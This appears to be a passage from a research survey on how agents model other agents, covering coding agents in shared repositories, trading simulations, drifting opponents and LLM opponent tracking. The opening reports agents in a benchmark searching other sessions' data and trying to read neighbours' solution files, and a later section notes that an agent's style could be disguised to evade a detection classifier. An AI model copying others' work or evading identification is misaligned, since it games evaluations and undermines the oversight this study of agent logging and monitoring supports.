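Agents on a shared machine can see each other's work even when nobody intended it. In tests for *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026), some agents looked for the work of others running in parallel. In 72 of about 43,000 runs, an agent searched a database of other sessions. Others tried to open their neighbours' solution files. File permissions blocked them, but all the agents had access to the same temporary folder. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes groups of four agents that had a shared scratch store but weren't told it was shared. They found and used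 each other's results within 20 steps. They also wrote to the store about as often when no other agent could see it, so they probably weren't writing for each other.

| | Stock exchange's order book | Polymarket's trade record | Code repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Visible, except for hidden parts of orders | Completed trades only | The finished change, but not the attempts before it |
| Situation | The book, but not the trader's holdings or aims | Past trades, but not the trader's beliefs | The files at the time, but usually not the agent's instructions |
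| Identity | Hidden | Hidden | An account name, which may be a human developer's |
| Link between actions | Hidden | Visible for each trader | Visible for each account, which several agents may use |

More information about another agent's actions doesn't always help. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents separate requests for the same codebase. In the hardest tasks, both requests required changes to the same code, and combining two independent solutions would fail. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests satisfied them in 62% of these tasks. Two agents working in parallel without knowing about each other satisfied both in 16%. Telling each agent that it had a peer raised this to 26%, but the difference could be due to chance, and telling them made no difference on average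 across six setups with open-weight models.

The agents succeeded 54% of the time when they took turns, with the second starting from the first one's finished code. Mediratta and colleagues then let agents that took turns see the history of each other's edits. This raised the share of hand-offs in which an agent overwrote the earlier work from 15% to 30%. Agents often compared the other agent's edits with their own request, judged them to be mistakes and replaced them. Without the history, they sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and built on it.

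These agents could see what the other had done but not what its developer had asked for. In another version, the researchers gave each of two agents working in parallel the other's request word for word and told them to communicate and solve both. They succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 32% for the best setup that relied on messages alone. Some of the gain may come from the instruction to solve both, which changed each agent's job. Still, of everything the researchers showed parallel agents, the other agent's request seems to have helped the most.

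Account names also don't always show whether a person or an agent did the work, because developers often run coding agents under their own accounts (Ghaleb, 2026, *AgenTag*). At least 5% of the supposedly human pull requests (proposed code changes) in Ghaleb's data contained explicit signs of AI help.

Ghaleb trained a classifier to recognise five coding agents from 33,580 pull requests, after removing signatures and product names. Its average F-score was 0.96 when common agents counted for more and 0.84 when all five counted equally. The F-score for Claude Code, the rarest in the data, was only 0.56. Nearly all the useful information came from how the agents described their changes. On a more balanced sample, descriptions and commit messages gave an F-score of 0.89, while the code alone gave 0.59.

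Unlike the order-book classifiers, this one learned from real labels, because some agents use their own accounts and others leave signatures. But it recognises products rather than individual agents, so two copies of Codex that work for different developers, with different instructions, get the same label. An operator could also try to disguise an agent by telling it to describe its changes in a different style.

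Linking actions by account also causes problems when several agents, or an agent and a person, share the account, because it mixes their actions. Wilinski and colleagues tested a similar case by combining each non-noise trader's orders with those of two noise traders. With 18 statistics, the classifier's accuracy on these traders fell from about 97% to 91%. Most kinds remained easy to recognise, but the classifier's recognition rate for two of the four kinds of fundamentalist fell from about 80% to about 10%.

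### Predicting when the others' next moves are unknown

An agent with a complete record of the past still doesn't know what the other agents will do next. Ni and colleagues used Polymarket and the board game Diplomacy to measure how much this matters. In Diplomacy, seven players write their orders in secret, and the orders take effect at the same time. Everyone can see the board and all past orders, including which player gave each order, so the first premise holds almost perfectly.

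The researchers asked language models to predict the next board, giving them either every player's new orders or only those of the player they were advising. A version of Qwen3-8B that the researchers had trained on past games predicted the whole board correctly 65.1% of the time with all the orders, but only 20.8% of the time with one player's. In phases when units move and fight, its accuracy was 30.8% with all the orders and 1.8% with one player's, no better than assuming that all the other players did nothing.

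On Polymarket, the model had to predict whether a price would fall, stay the same or rise over the next hour. Its accuracy dropped only from 65.5% to 60.2% when it didn't know the other traders' orders. Many of the test cases began with a large order from the trader the model was advising, and that order might move the price by itself. Knowing the others' orders made more difference when this trader was idle.

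These gaps show the gain from knowing exactly what the other players are about to do, which is more than any opponent model could provide. The main comparison also gave the models no record of earlier rounds, so they could not learn the habits of particular players. Adding that record helped a little in most cases, but scores stayed well below those of models shown all the orders. Asking Qwen3-8B to also predict the other players' behaviour raised its Diplomacy score only from 20.8% to 22.9%. Using a larger model hardly helped either, since the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 20.1%.

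To choose a best response, an agent also has to predict the results of actions it has not taken. Ni and colleagues tested this in Diplomacy, where the rules determine what different orders would have led to. They looked at cases in which changing one player's orders would have left the next board the same. Given only that player's orders, Qwen3-8B still predicted a change 59.6% of the time, compared with 29.4% when it was also given the other players' orders. Without the others' orders, the model has to guess them, and it may guess differently for each option. Part of the difference it predicts between two options would then come from those guesses.

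Leaving other agents' orders out of a model's input can make planning worse than the prediction scores suggest. In one test, an agent used a model to choose the best of up to ten sets of orders. When the model's input included everyone's orders, the agent did almost as well as if it had checked each option with the game's own rules. When the input included only the agent's own orders, adding options raised the predicted result of the chosen set but not the actual result. With more options, it is more likely that one looks good only because of a prediction error.

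### Agent identifiers and activity logs

Better records could supply some of the missing information. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) assesses real-time monitoring, activity logs, and identifiers that show whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction and, if so, which one. It also discusses their implications for privacy and the concentration of power.

A permanent identifier would let agents link each other's actions, as in the example of trader 17. Even if nobody lies about identity, this works only if the identifier belongs to one agent and stays with it. If an operator gives an agent a new identifier every session, other agents can't link its actions across sessions. If all copies of an agent share one, its record mixes behaviour under many different instructions. An identifier also doesn't record the situation in which the agent acted.

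Activity logs could fill that gap. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes logs of all an agent's inputs and outputs, including those of the separate parts of its scaffold, with times and identifiers. According to the survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), logs need the inputs and results of each operation as well as a record of which operation ran, when, and whether it succeeded. Software agents are easier to record than people. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design them to keep detailed records automatically, although visibility into them remains limited in practice.

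The fullest logs are intended for investigators and may contain personal data, and other agents would probably not have access to them. Stock exchanges already make traders' names available to the regulator but not to rival traders. Even a reader with the complete log may struggle to find the agent and the step responsible for a failure. Doing this by hand often takes a lot of work, so *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tests language models on the task.

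In a marketplace, there is also a good reason to hide each agent's log from the others. If an agent may pay up to €200 for a bicycle, its log contains that limit, and a seller who could read it would ask for €200. Agents working on one company's codebase have less to hide. They could publish the request they are working on and the files they expect to change. This would reveal much less than a full log and supply what the coding agents in the experiment by Mediratta and colleagues seemed to need most.

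## Whether a strategy stays the same long enough to be learned

A model of another agent summarises that agent's past behaviour. It is useful only if the agent keeps behaving that way long enough for the modeller to learn the strategy and then benefit from knowing it. The second premise of the argument for transfer is that agents do this. Sometimes an agent changes its strategy because another agent is modelling it, but many changes have nothing to do with the modeller, such as when a bank installs a new trading program or a developer rewrites a coding agent's instructions.

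### Learning and replacement

A player who always throws rock six times in ten has a fixed strategy, and anyone who counts the throws can learn it. The Gjerstad-Dickhaut trader has a fixed learning rule, so its offers change as the market does. For the seller with a cost of 50, the most profitable ask was 62 until an ask of 61 went unsold, and then it was 60. An observer who only averages the seller's past asks won't expect the change, but one who knows the rule and the cost can calculate the new ask from the public record. If the seller's owner installs a different program, the old asks and the old rule are little help in predicting the next ask.

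Knowing the rule would also have helped the two players who used fictitious play. After both have opened with rock, a player who knows the other's rule can predict paper and throw scissors. The survey *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) similarly notes that if an agent has access to the way its opponents learn, their learning no longer makes its training non-stationary. Few agents outside the laboratory have that access.

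An agent's past actions may not show whether it has learned something or has a new strategy. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues distinguish smooth changes from abrupt ones, but learning can also change an agent's actions abruptly. The players in the fictitious-play example switched from paper to scissors in a single round while following the same rule throughout.

### An opponent that switches every 40 rounds

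Suppose an opponent in a repeated game has two actions, 1 and 0. It chooses action 1 with probability 0.8 for 40 rounds, then 0.3 for the next 40, and keeps alternating. The modeller doesn't know this, and estimates the probability of action 1 as the share of 1s in the last 20 rounds.

Even when all 20 rounds come from the same strategy, the estimate is a little off by chance. Its standard error is

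$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{20}},$$

or about 0.09 when $p$ is 0.8 and 0.10 when $p$ is 0.3.

The larger errors come after the opponent switches strategy. In the first round of a new phase, all the modeller's data come from the old strategy. Ten rounds later, half still do, and the estimate averages 0.55, which matches neither strategy. Old data stay in the window for 20 rounds after each switch, so the estimate includes them in half of all rounds.

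Now suppose the modeller gains a point when it matches the opponent's action and loses one when it doesn't. It should choose 1 whenever it estimates that the opponent is more likely to choose 1. When the opponent's probability of choosing 1 drops from 0.8 to 0.3, the modeller's estimate takes about 12 rounds to fall to a half, and until then the modeller averages −0.4 points a round instead of 0.4. When the probability rises back to 0.8, the estimate takes about eight rounds to reach a half, and the modeller averages −0.6 instead of 0.6. Over 80 rounds, these delays reduce its score by about 20 points from the 40 that a player who always knew the current strategy would earn.

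The loss is the same in every cycle, so regret, the shortfall from the best possible play, grows in proportion to the number of rounds. DiGiovanni (2021) notes that it is easy to construct games in which failing to adapt has this result.

A shorter window recovers sooner but is noisier. The last column below gives the typical error over a full cycle (the square root of the average squared error).

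| Rounds in the window | Error from chance alone | Rounds per phase with old data | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 to 0.20 | 5 of 40 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.13 to 0.14 | 10 of 40 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.09 to 0.10 | 20 of 40 | 0.23 |
| 40 | 0.06 to 0.07 | 40 of 40 | 0.30 |

A modeller who ignored the history and always guessed 0.55 would be wrong by 0.25 in every round. The 20-round window is only slightly better, and the 40-round window is worse. If the opponent switched every 400 rounds instead, the best window would be about 30 rounds, with a typical error of about 0.11. The best window therefore depends on how often the opponent changes, which the modeller usually doesn't know in advance.

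### Discounting old data and detecting changes

Instead of dropping old rounds all at once, a modeller can let them fade. After each round, it moves its estimate a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the latest action $x_t$:

$$\hat{p}_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,\hat{p}_t + \alpha x_t.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate is about as noisy as a 20-round average. Data from before a switch still have 48% of the weight after seven rounds and 12% after 20. A larger $\alpha$ reduces the weight of old data faster but makes the estimate noisier.

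Change detection can do better, because the modeller keeps its old data until it has a reason to discard them. It works especially well if the modeller knows the possible strategies. Suppose the modeller knows that the opponent's probability of a 1 is either 0.8 or 0.3, and allows for a 1 in 40 chance of a switch each round. A 0 is 3.5 times as likely under the second strategy as under the first. Even if the modeller was almost certain of the first, three 0s in a row are enough to make the second more likely.

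An agent that doesn't know the possible strategies can watch its own prediction errors to detect when an opponent changes strategy. In *Learning Against Non-Stationary Opponents in Double Auctions*, Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues propose DriftER, which predicts what will happen at each step and records whether it was right. While the opponent stays the same, the error rate should fall as the model improves. DriftER calculates a confidence limit for the error rate, and if the limit rises in enough of the most recent steps, it discards the model and starts learning again. A single odd action by the opponent doesn't trigger relearning. An older method compared successive models at fixed intervals, but the best interval was clear only after the game had ended.

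The group tested DriftER in PowerTAC, a simulated energy market where brokers buy and sell electricity up to 24 hours ahead. They compared it with rivals including TacTex, the 2013 champion, which adapted Tesauro's model of a double auction and learned from all the data since the start of the game. The opponent bid one fixed price for the first half of the game and a higher one for the second. DriftER detected the switch sooner than an existing method for opponents that change strategy, and it did better on profit and accuracy. However, one jump between two fixed prices is about the simplest change an opponent could make. Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues later proved in *Efficiently detecting switches against non-stationary opponents* (2017) that DriftER detects switches with high probability.

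A detector can also miss a change because of how the modeller plays. Suppose a rival always bids 40, and a bidder who sees only wins and losses has learned to bid 41. If the rival drops to 20, the bidder still wins every time, as it expected, and doesn't discover that 21 would now be enough. DriftER therefore keeps trying other actions at random even when it already has a good reply, which in an auction means accepting an occasional loss.

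Detecting a change in strategy saves more time if the agent already knows the new strategy. The method in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) continually estimates how badly its assumed strategy predicts the opponent's actions. When the error grows too large, it switches to the response for the most likely known strategy instead of learning one from scratch. It processes each observation as it arrives and stores none, so it can run on small devices.

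No detector can keep up with an opponent that changes fast enough. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018), a learning agent faced a partner that switched between cooperating and defecting. In one game, the experimenters varied the time between switches from 50 to 200 episodes. The agent needed several episodes to recognise what its partner was doing, so the partner might switch again before the agent had adjusted. The agent's accuracy fell when the switches came quickly.

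### Fixed traders in moving markets

The background agents in a trading simulation are fixed programs, so the simulation has a kind of stationarity that real markets lack. But even fixed programs can perform very differently when market conditions change.

Researchers have long tested trading strategies in a type of market that the economist Vernon Smith introduced in 1962. In it, all traders receive their instructions at the same moment, and the equilibrium price stays constant apart from an occasional jump. The Adaptive-Aggressive strategy, which Vytelingum published in 2006, suits these conditions. It measures volatility by how far recent trades were from its estimate of the equilibrium price, and it ignores any trend in that price.

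Cliff tested a version of Adaptive-Aggressive adapted to order books alongside three other strategies. One, ZIP, adjusts its profit margin as it learns; another makes random offers that avoid a loss. The third, Shaver, beats the best price in the order book by one cent whenever it can without losing money. In Smith's type of market, all four earned about the same when averaged over every possible mix of them. Cliff then made the equilibrium price follow a day's recorded prices for a real asset, using six assets that included IBM shares, copper and the pound against the dollar. Over 1.7 million such sessions, Adaptive-Aggressive came third, well behind ZIP and Shaver.

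Cliff concluded that Adaptive-Aggressive had only looked dominant because its design fitted the usual experiments, but its reputation also came partly from a lack of testing. Snashall and Cliff (2019), in *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate*, went back to the original type of market and ran over a million sessions that included GDX, the trader that plans several offers ahead. When prices were steady, GDX and Adaptive-Aggressive were roughly level, and which came first depended on the market and the other traders.

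Changing prices still affected the results. Snashall and Cliff tested nine markets in which the equilibrium price jumped or kept moving, and GDX earned more than Adaptive-Aggressive in all nine. On average, GDX captured 94% of the expected maximum profit, compared with 90% for Adaptive-Aggressive. When random traders replaced ZIP, the figures were 90% and 85%.

The best strategy also depends on who else is in the market. Snashall and Cliff describe an earlier experiment by Vach in which one ZIP trader did better than the five Adaptive-Aggressive traders it competed with, with an efficiency of 99.5% compared with their 88.5%. So a best response can go out of date when traders join or leave, even if no trader's program changes.

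None of these tests changed a trader's code during a session, so they show how moving prices and different rivals affect fixed strategies. In real markets, the strategies change too. Snashall and Cliff point out that automated systems have replaced most human traders within about 15 years. Banks keep the details of their trading programs secret, so an outsider may learn about a new one only from its effects.

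Recorded orders can bring some of these changes into a simulation. If a real firm changed its strategy halfway through the recording, the change is in the data. But Lejmi notes that recorded orders don't react to the learner.

### What changes in a shared deployment

An AI agent's strategy depends on its model, scaffold, instructions and context (the text the model receives when it acts). Any of these can change while the account name shown to other agents stays the same.

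The most obvious change is a new model. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026. The company deliberately limited the model's ability to hack, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). An agent that had learned what an older Moonshot model could do on a shared server could not assume the new one would do the same. Seventeen days later, Anthropic announced another new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If an agent had spent September studying others running on these companies' models, much of what it learned could have been out of date by mid-November, although some operators keep an older version for a while. A new generation may also differ from the last in how it treats other agents' work.

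This matters more when the modeller rarely sees the other agent act. A marketplace agent that makes 40 offers a day provides as many observations in one day as a whole phase of the switching example. A coding agent that submits five pull requests a week takes eight weeks to provide that many, and by then it may be running on a different model.

Editing an agent's instructions can change its behaviour just as abruptly and takes much less work. If a developer tells a coding agent to run every test before it submits a change, its submissions may immediately become slower and larger. When the instructions are in a file in the repository, others can see the edit and its date, and stop relying on older observations before prediction errors build up. On a marketplace, a seller's instructions are usually private, so others have to infer the edit from changes in behaviour.

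Memory is more like a fixed learning rule. An agent that keeps notes between sessions may behave differently in its tenth session than in its first, even though its model and instructions are the same. Another agent that could read the notes might anticipate some of these changes. An agent that keeps no notes starts each session fresh, which makes its first moves easier to predict. But it also won't remember agreements from earlier sessions, such as one to leave the payment code alone.

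In a marketplace, the other agent may not come back. Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers, in *Learning against sequential opponents in repeated stochastic games*, argue that real-world learners are more likely to meet the same situation with changing counterparties than to play one fixed group repeatedly. A buyer's knowledge of bicycle sellers in general may therefore stay useful longer than its knowledge of any one seller. The Gjerstad-Dickhaut estimate has this advantage because it pools everyone's offers.

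### How well language models track an opponent

An agent built on a language model could adapt by using the history of play in its context to predict what the other agent will do next. *Beyond Successful Play*, from October 2026, tests this with a repeated game of hide-and-seek. In each of 50 rounds, both players choose one of two hiding places at the same time. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider gets the opposite. In ordinary play, the language model sees only the earlier choices and its own payoffs.

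The model's opponents are programs. Some follow simple habits, such as repeating a choice after a win. Others learn. The simplest of these estimates how often the model chooses each place, and more advanced ones assume that the model is also learning about them. Their choices change during a match, but their learning rules stay fixed. Because the researchers know the exact probability of every choice an opponent makes, they can score the model's forecasts as well as its winnings. Scoring forecasts separately is useful because the model can choose well even when its forecast is poor. If a hider will go left with probability 0.55, a seeker should go left whether its forecast is 0.51 or 0.99.

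Larger models did not reliably play better. Against one of the advanced learners, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost 13 points a match as seeker and 16 as hider, while the 3-billion-parameter version lost 5 and 11.

The researchers then trained the 7-billion-parameter version to forecast the opponent's choices in recorded matches, where its forecasts could not influence the opponent. Its mean squared error was 0.012 when it was given the opponent's specification (its type, settings and starting state) and 0.052 on the same decisions without it. These figures correspond to typical errors of 0.11 and 0.23 in the probability. A constant guess of 0.5 had a mean squared error of 0.059 on another set of matches. Leaving the specification out of half the training examples reduced the error on forecasts made without it by about a third, compared with further training that always included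 it, but made forecasts for the simplest learner worse.

When GPT-5.4 knew a changing opponent's learning rule, its forecast was within 0.001 of the true probability in 52 of 54 rounds. This is good evidence that a fixed learning rule makes an opponent predictable, but GPT-5.4 needed the exact rule, which other agents in a shared deployment would rarely have.

Without the rules, GPT-5.4 had trouble inferring what the opponent expected it to do next. In one test, its estimates of this belief were less accurate than a constant guess. In another, replacing its estimates with the true beliefs lowered the error of its forecasts from 0.043 to 0.015 and raised the share of decisions on which it chose the best action from 67% to 96%. This comparison covered only 54 decisions, and knowing the opponent's belief makes this game much easier, because a hider that expects the seeker to go left will probably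 go right. Still, GPT-5.4 was clearly better at using a correct belief than at inferring one.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found problems even when the opponent's strategy stayed the same. Their main tests used three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In one two-action game, each model played repeated rounds against an opponent that chose its actions with fixed probabilities. The researchers asked the models what they believed about the opponent. They also trained linear classifiers to read the same information from the models' activations, and the classifiers were usually more accurate than the models' own reports.

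To see how the beliefs changed, Sobotka and colleagues compared them with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. When an opponent of type 1 or type 2 takes action $a$, the log of the odds between the types should change by

$$\log \frac{\pi_1(a)}{\pi_2(a)},$$

where $\pi_1(a)$ and $\pi_2(a)$ are the probabilities that each type would take that action. In the switching example, seeing a 0 should lower the log odds of the first strategy by about 1.25, whether it happens in round 2 or round 30.

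At first, the changes in the models' internal beliefs followed this rule fairly well, but by round 10 the correlation between the actual and the correct changes had fallen to less than half its initial value. Llama 3.1's changes were about the right size early on but later became too small. The opponent's first and most recent actions were also the easiest to recover from Llama's internal activations, and those in the middle were the hardest. An agent like this would probably be slow to detect a new strategy late in a long session, although the experiment didn't include opponents that switched.

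The models also made poor use of what they had inferred. In about 95% of games, a model would have earned more by playing the best response to its own internal beliefs. Putting those beliefs into the prompt changed the models' choices but did not consistently raise their payoffs. In a different game, GPT-5.4 did benefit when its prompt included the true beliefs.

*SOM* (structured opponent modelling) gives the language model a more explicit method. After each round, the model generates possible reasons for the opponent's action, and a program turns them into a graph that links what the opponent saw to the possible reasons, and those reasons to the action. To make a prediction, the model follows the graph step by step, using examples of reasoning that led to correct predictions about the same opponent.

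The researchers tested this with GPT-4o in a game where players pick a number from 1 to 100 and whoever is closest to 80% of the group's average wins. Against an opponent that reasoned step by step, SOM reduced prediction error from 43.0% to 25.3% and raised the win rate from 4% to 61%. Much of the gain in wins came from adding the intermediate reasons to the graph. Averaged over seven kinds of opponent, SOM won 53% of the time, compared with 45% for the next best method.

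These results are better evidence about learning a strategy than about noticing that it has changed. For the main comparisons, the researchers let SOM build its graph over five practice games and then kept the structure fixed. When SOM does update the graph, it keeps the reasons that have come up most often. After a long run against one strategy, it could therefore drop a reason that explains a new strategy before that reason has come up often enough to be kept.

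One language model can also use the graph and examples that another has built. With those built by GPT-4o, the much smaller LLaMA-3-8B reduced its prediction error against the same opponent from 76.1% to 45.8%. An agent that begins each session with a new context could likewise load a saved model of its colleagues, then check its first few predictions in case one of them has changed since the last session.

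## When the other agent is modelling you

The third premise of the argument for transfer is that modelling and responding to another agent does not change that agent in ways the model omits. A seller may cut its prices because its owner has edited its instructions, which has nothing to do with any buyer. But it may also cut them because one buyer keeps refusing its offers, and that buyer's model of the seller will be wrong if it omits the refusals.

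An agent can affect others through a shared resource, by moving a price or lengthening a queue, even if none of them knows it exists. It can also affect them through the conclusions they draw from watching it.

### The small-trader assumption

In a large market, a trader can usually treat the price as given, because its own orders hardly move it. Suppose a share trades at \$100, and each of the other traders will sell 10 shares for every dollar the price rises above that. One buyer values the shares at \$110 each and has room for 80 of them. With $n$ traders in all, buying $q$ shares brings the price to

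$$p = 100 + \frac{q}{10(n-1)},$$

and the buyer pays this price for every share. A buyer that ignores its own effect expects to pay \$100, so it buys all 80 and expects a profit of \$800.

| Traders | Price after buying 80 | Profit from 80 | Best number to buy | Profit from the best number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | \$108.00 | \$160 | 50 | \$250 |
| 10 | \$100.89 | \$729 | 80 | \$729 |
| 1,000 | \$100.01 | \$799 | 80 | \$799 |

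With only one seller, each extra share the buyer purchases makes all the others noticeably more expensive, so the buyer does better by purchasing fewer. With ten traders, the buyer's price forecast is off by 89 cents, but it still buys the right amount. With 1,000 traders, the error is less than a cent.

The number of traders is only a rough guide to how far an order moves the price, which depends on the order's size relative to the market. A fund with room for 80,000 shares would push the price to \$108.01 even among 1,000 traders.

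The calculation also assumes that the sellers follow a fixed rule. A lone seller who works out that the buyer values the shares at \$110 could refuse to sell for less than \$109. The buyer then has to consider what the seller believes about the buyer, and perhaps pretend to be less interested. If one of 999 sellers held out for \$109, the buyer would buy from the others. Competition therefore protects a small trader from being outguessed as well as from moving the price.

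When a market is large enough, adapting to the other traders may add little. Wright and Wellman (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, found that well-calibrated traders with simple fixed rules earned nearly as much as adaptive ones in simulations. But good calibration depends on knowing the market in advance, and a newcomer to a shared server or marketplace may not have that knowledge.

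Many shared deployments are closer to the top row of the table. Suppose each agent runs 10 test jobs an hour on a shared server, and one of them doubles that to 20. The total load rises by 0.1% if there are 1,000 agents, by 10% if there are ten, and by half if there are two. An agent that has learned when the server is quiet could make that hour busy by using it, and another agent might then move its jobs. The small-trader assumption may hold in a large online marketplace while a buyer is browsing, but not once the buyer starts negotiating with one seller.

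### Beliefs that confirm themselves

An agent that accounts for its own influence needs a model of that influence, and it may never observe anything that contradicts a wrong model. Wellman and Hu (1998) studied this in a simulated exchange economy in *Conjectural Equilibrium in Multiagent Learning*. They began with competitive agents, which take prices as given, and then introduced a strategic learner, which modelled how the other agents would respond to it.

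The system reliably settled into a conjectural equilibrium, where each agent does what is best given its expectations, and what it observes agrees with them. Those expectations may still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. Wellman and Hu found that the result depended heavily on the learner's initial belief, because its actions tended to fulfil its expectations. Depending on that belief, the learner could end up better or worse off than if it had never tried to model the others.

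The same thing can happen in the two-trader market above. Suppose the buyer believes that each share it buys raises the price by a fixed amount. After each day, it corrects its estimate of the starting price so that its model fits the price it just paid, but it never revises the rise per share. Eventually it buys the same number of shares every day and pays exactly the price it expects.

| Believed rise per share | Shares bought | Price paid | Profit |
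|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | \$108 | \$160 |
| \$0.10 (correct) | 50 | \$105 | \$250 |
| \$0.15 | 40 | \$104 | \$240 |
| \$0.90 | 10 | \$101 | \$90 |

A buyer with a slightly wrong model does almost as well as one with the correct model. But a buyer that expects each share it buys to raise the price by 90 cents earns less than one that ignores its own effect on the price. It predicts that buying 20 shares would push the price to \$110 and leave no profit, when they would actually cost \$102 each and earn it \$160.

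To find this out, the buyer would have to buy an amount that is a mistake according to its model. The first few days also provide some evidence, because the buyer is still adjusting its purchases and could compare the prices it paid. In a real market, though, prices move for many other reasons, so the effect of a few extra shares would be hard to detect.

Experimenting has its own risks when the other agent is watching, because exploratory actions may influence that agent in unintended ways, as Albrecht and Stone note. Before choosing an action, some type-based methods therefore calculate what it might reveal about the other agent's type and how that could affect the rest of the interaction.

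A coding agent can fall into the same trap as the buyer. If it believes a reviewer rejects every change to the payment code, it will stop submitting such changes. The reviewer then has no chance to accept one, so the agent's records will stay consistent with its belief.

### Reasoning about the other agent's reasoning

Recursive methods simulate the other agent's reasoning about the modeller. They stop at some depth and assume something simple there, such as random choice. Each agent using such a method believes that it reasons more deeply than the other, as Albrecht and Stone point out, so at least one of them is wrong when two such agents meet.

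Overestimating the other agent's reasoning can lead to a worse result than ignoring it. Suppose two players have just thrown rock. A level-0 player repeats its last throw. A level-1 player expects this and throws paper. A level-2 player expects paper and throws scissors. If the opponent is really at level 0, it throws rock again, so a level-2 player loses and a level-1 player wins.

*Online Learning about Other Agents in a Dynamic Multiagent System* (Hu and Wellman, 1998) compared different levels of recursion in a simulated double auction. Learning agents that assumed little about how the others reasoned generally did better than agents whose more elaborate assumptions were wrong. An agent with few assumptions can fit whatever the others actually do, without misreading the evidence because of a false account of their reasoning.

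Deeper models can still be useful. *Learning Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy* describes agents that choose the level of model they expect to bring the greatest gain. Modelling other agents helped in some conditions, but in others the extra effort was wasted.

Very deep recursion rarely seems worthwhile. In experiments described by Albrecht and Stone, simulated agents that played repeated rock-paper-scissors and negotiated with each other gained no significant benefit from reasoning beyond level 2. A model fitted to a large body of data on human play estimated people's average depth at 1.5. A marketplace agent that bargains with people may therefore do worse if it assumes they reason five levels deep.

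### When two learners can predict each other

Game theorists have asked whether two agents that model each other can ever predict each other correctly. The best-known positive answer is Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), in which players repeat a game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximises its expected return.

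"Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium" (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) proves that players in a repeated game who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and best-respond to them eventually predict future play accurately, if their beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually in use. The exact condition, absolute continuity, is that each player's beliefs give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under those strategies. Players can satisfy it with a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some probability, however small, to the strategies the others are really using. Play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'.

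The grain can be very small. Suppose a player gives a probability of 0.999 to the idea that its opponent tosses a fair coin, and 0.001 to the truth, which is that the coin lands heads 80% of the time. On average, each toss raises the log of the odds in favour of the truth by

$$0.8 \log\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \log\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.19.$$

The true hypothesis starts about 6.9 lower on this scale, so it takes about 36 tosses to become as probable as the alternative. If its starting probability were zero, it would stay at zero after any number of tosses.

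Absolute continuity is harder to satisfy than it may look, because the true strategies are those of players who are also learning. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) gave a different proof of convergence and argued that it casts doubt on the relevance of Kalai and Lehrer's result. Absolute continuity in effect requires the players to agree in advance about which events are possible. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium* (Sandroni, 2000) gave the first such conditions. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem concerns the long run of an endless game. In a game with a long but fixed number of rounds, absolute continuity does not guarantee even approximate equilibrium.

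The economist John Nachbar showed in several papers from 1997 onwards why the grain of truth condition is hard to satisfy. His argument is easiest to see in matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails. Player A wins if the coins match, and player B wins if they differ. Suppose each player thinks the other is tossing a weighted coin and tries to learn the weight. Whatever a player's estimate, one side will almost always look slightly better, so the player shows that side for certain. Because both players play optimally given their estimates, neither is tossing a coin, and each has given zero probability to the way the other actually plays.

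The players in the fictitious-play example earlier had the same problem. They treated each other's throws as draws from fixed frequencies, although each throw was fully determined by what came before. Nachbar argued more generally that in games like this it is hard to find any plausible family of beliefs that includes the players' own best responses. There are exceptions. In matching pennies, if both players start out certain that the other will toss a fair coin, tossing a fair coin is a best response for both, so both can be right without having learned anything.

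Foster and Young went further in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), because their result doesn't depend on what the players believe or how they learn. In their example, two players play matching pennies for snacks. If A wins, it gets an ice cream cone for two heads or a milkshake for two tails. If B wins, it gets a coke when A shows heads or a bag of chips when A shows tails. Neither player knows how much the other likes each snack.

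Suppose B has alternated between heads and tails for ten days, and tails is next. If A predicts tails, it will show tails. But if B is just as good at predicting, it will expect this and show heads. If both players choose a side with certainty, their predictions can't both be right, so at least one player must be randomising, and the other must know roughly with what probability.

A player that strictly maximises its expected payoff randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff. Suppose B thinks A will show heads with probability 0.127, and losing is worth nothing. Showing heads then wins B the chips with probability 0.873, and showing tails wins it the coke with probability 0.127. B is indifferent only if a coke is worth exactly 873/127, or about 6.87, times as much as the chips. B's tastes could take any value in a continuous range, but the first ten days could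 have gone in only finitely many ways, so B could have made only finitely many predictions. The probability of an exact tie is therefore zero, as it is on every other day.

James Jordan had used this argument in 1993 for players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead. Their conditions are as follows:

- The payoffs are those of a basic game, such as matching pennies, plus random amounts drawn once from a continuous distribution before play begins.
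- Everyone knows the distribution, but each player knows only its own payoffs.
- The game goes on forever, and everyone sees every action.
- Each player maximises its expected return exactly, given its forecasts.

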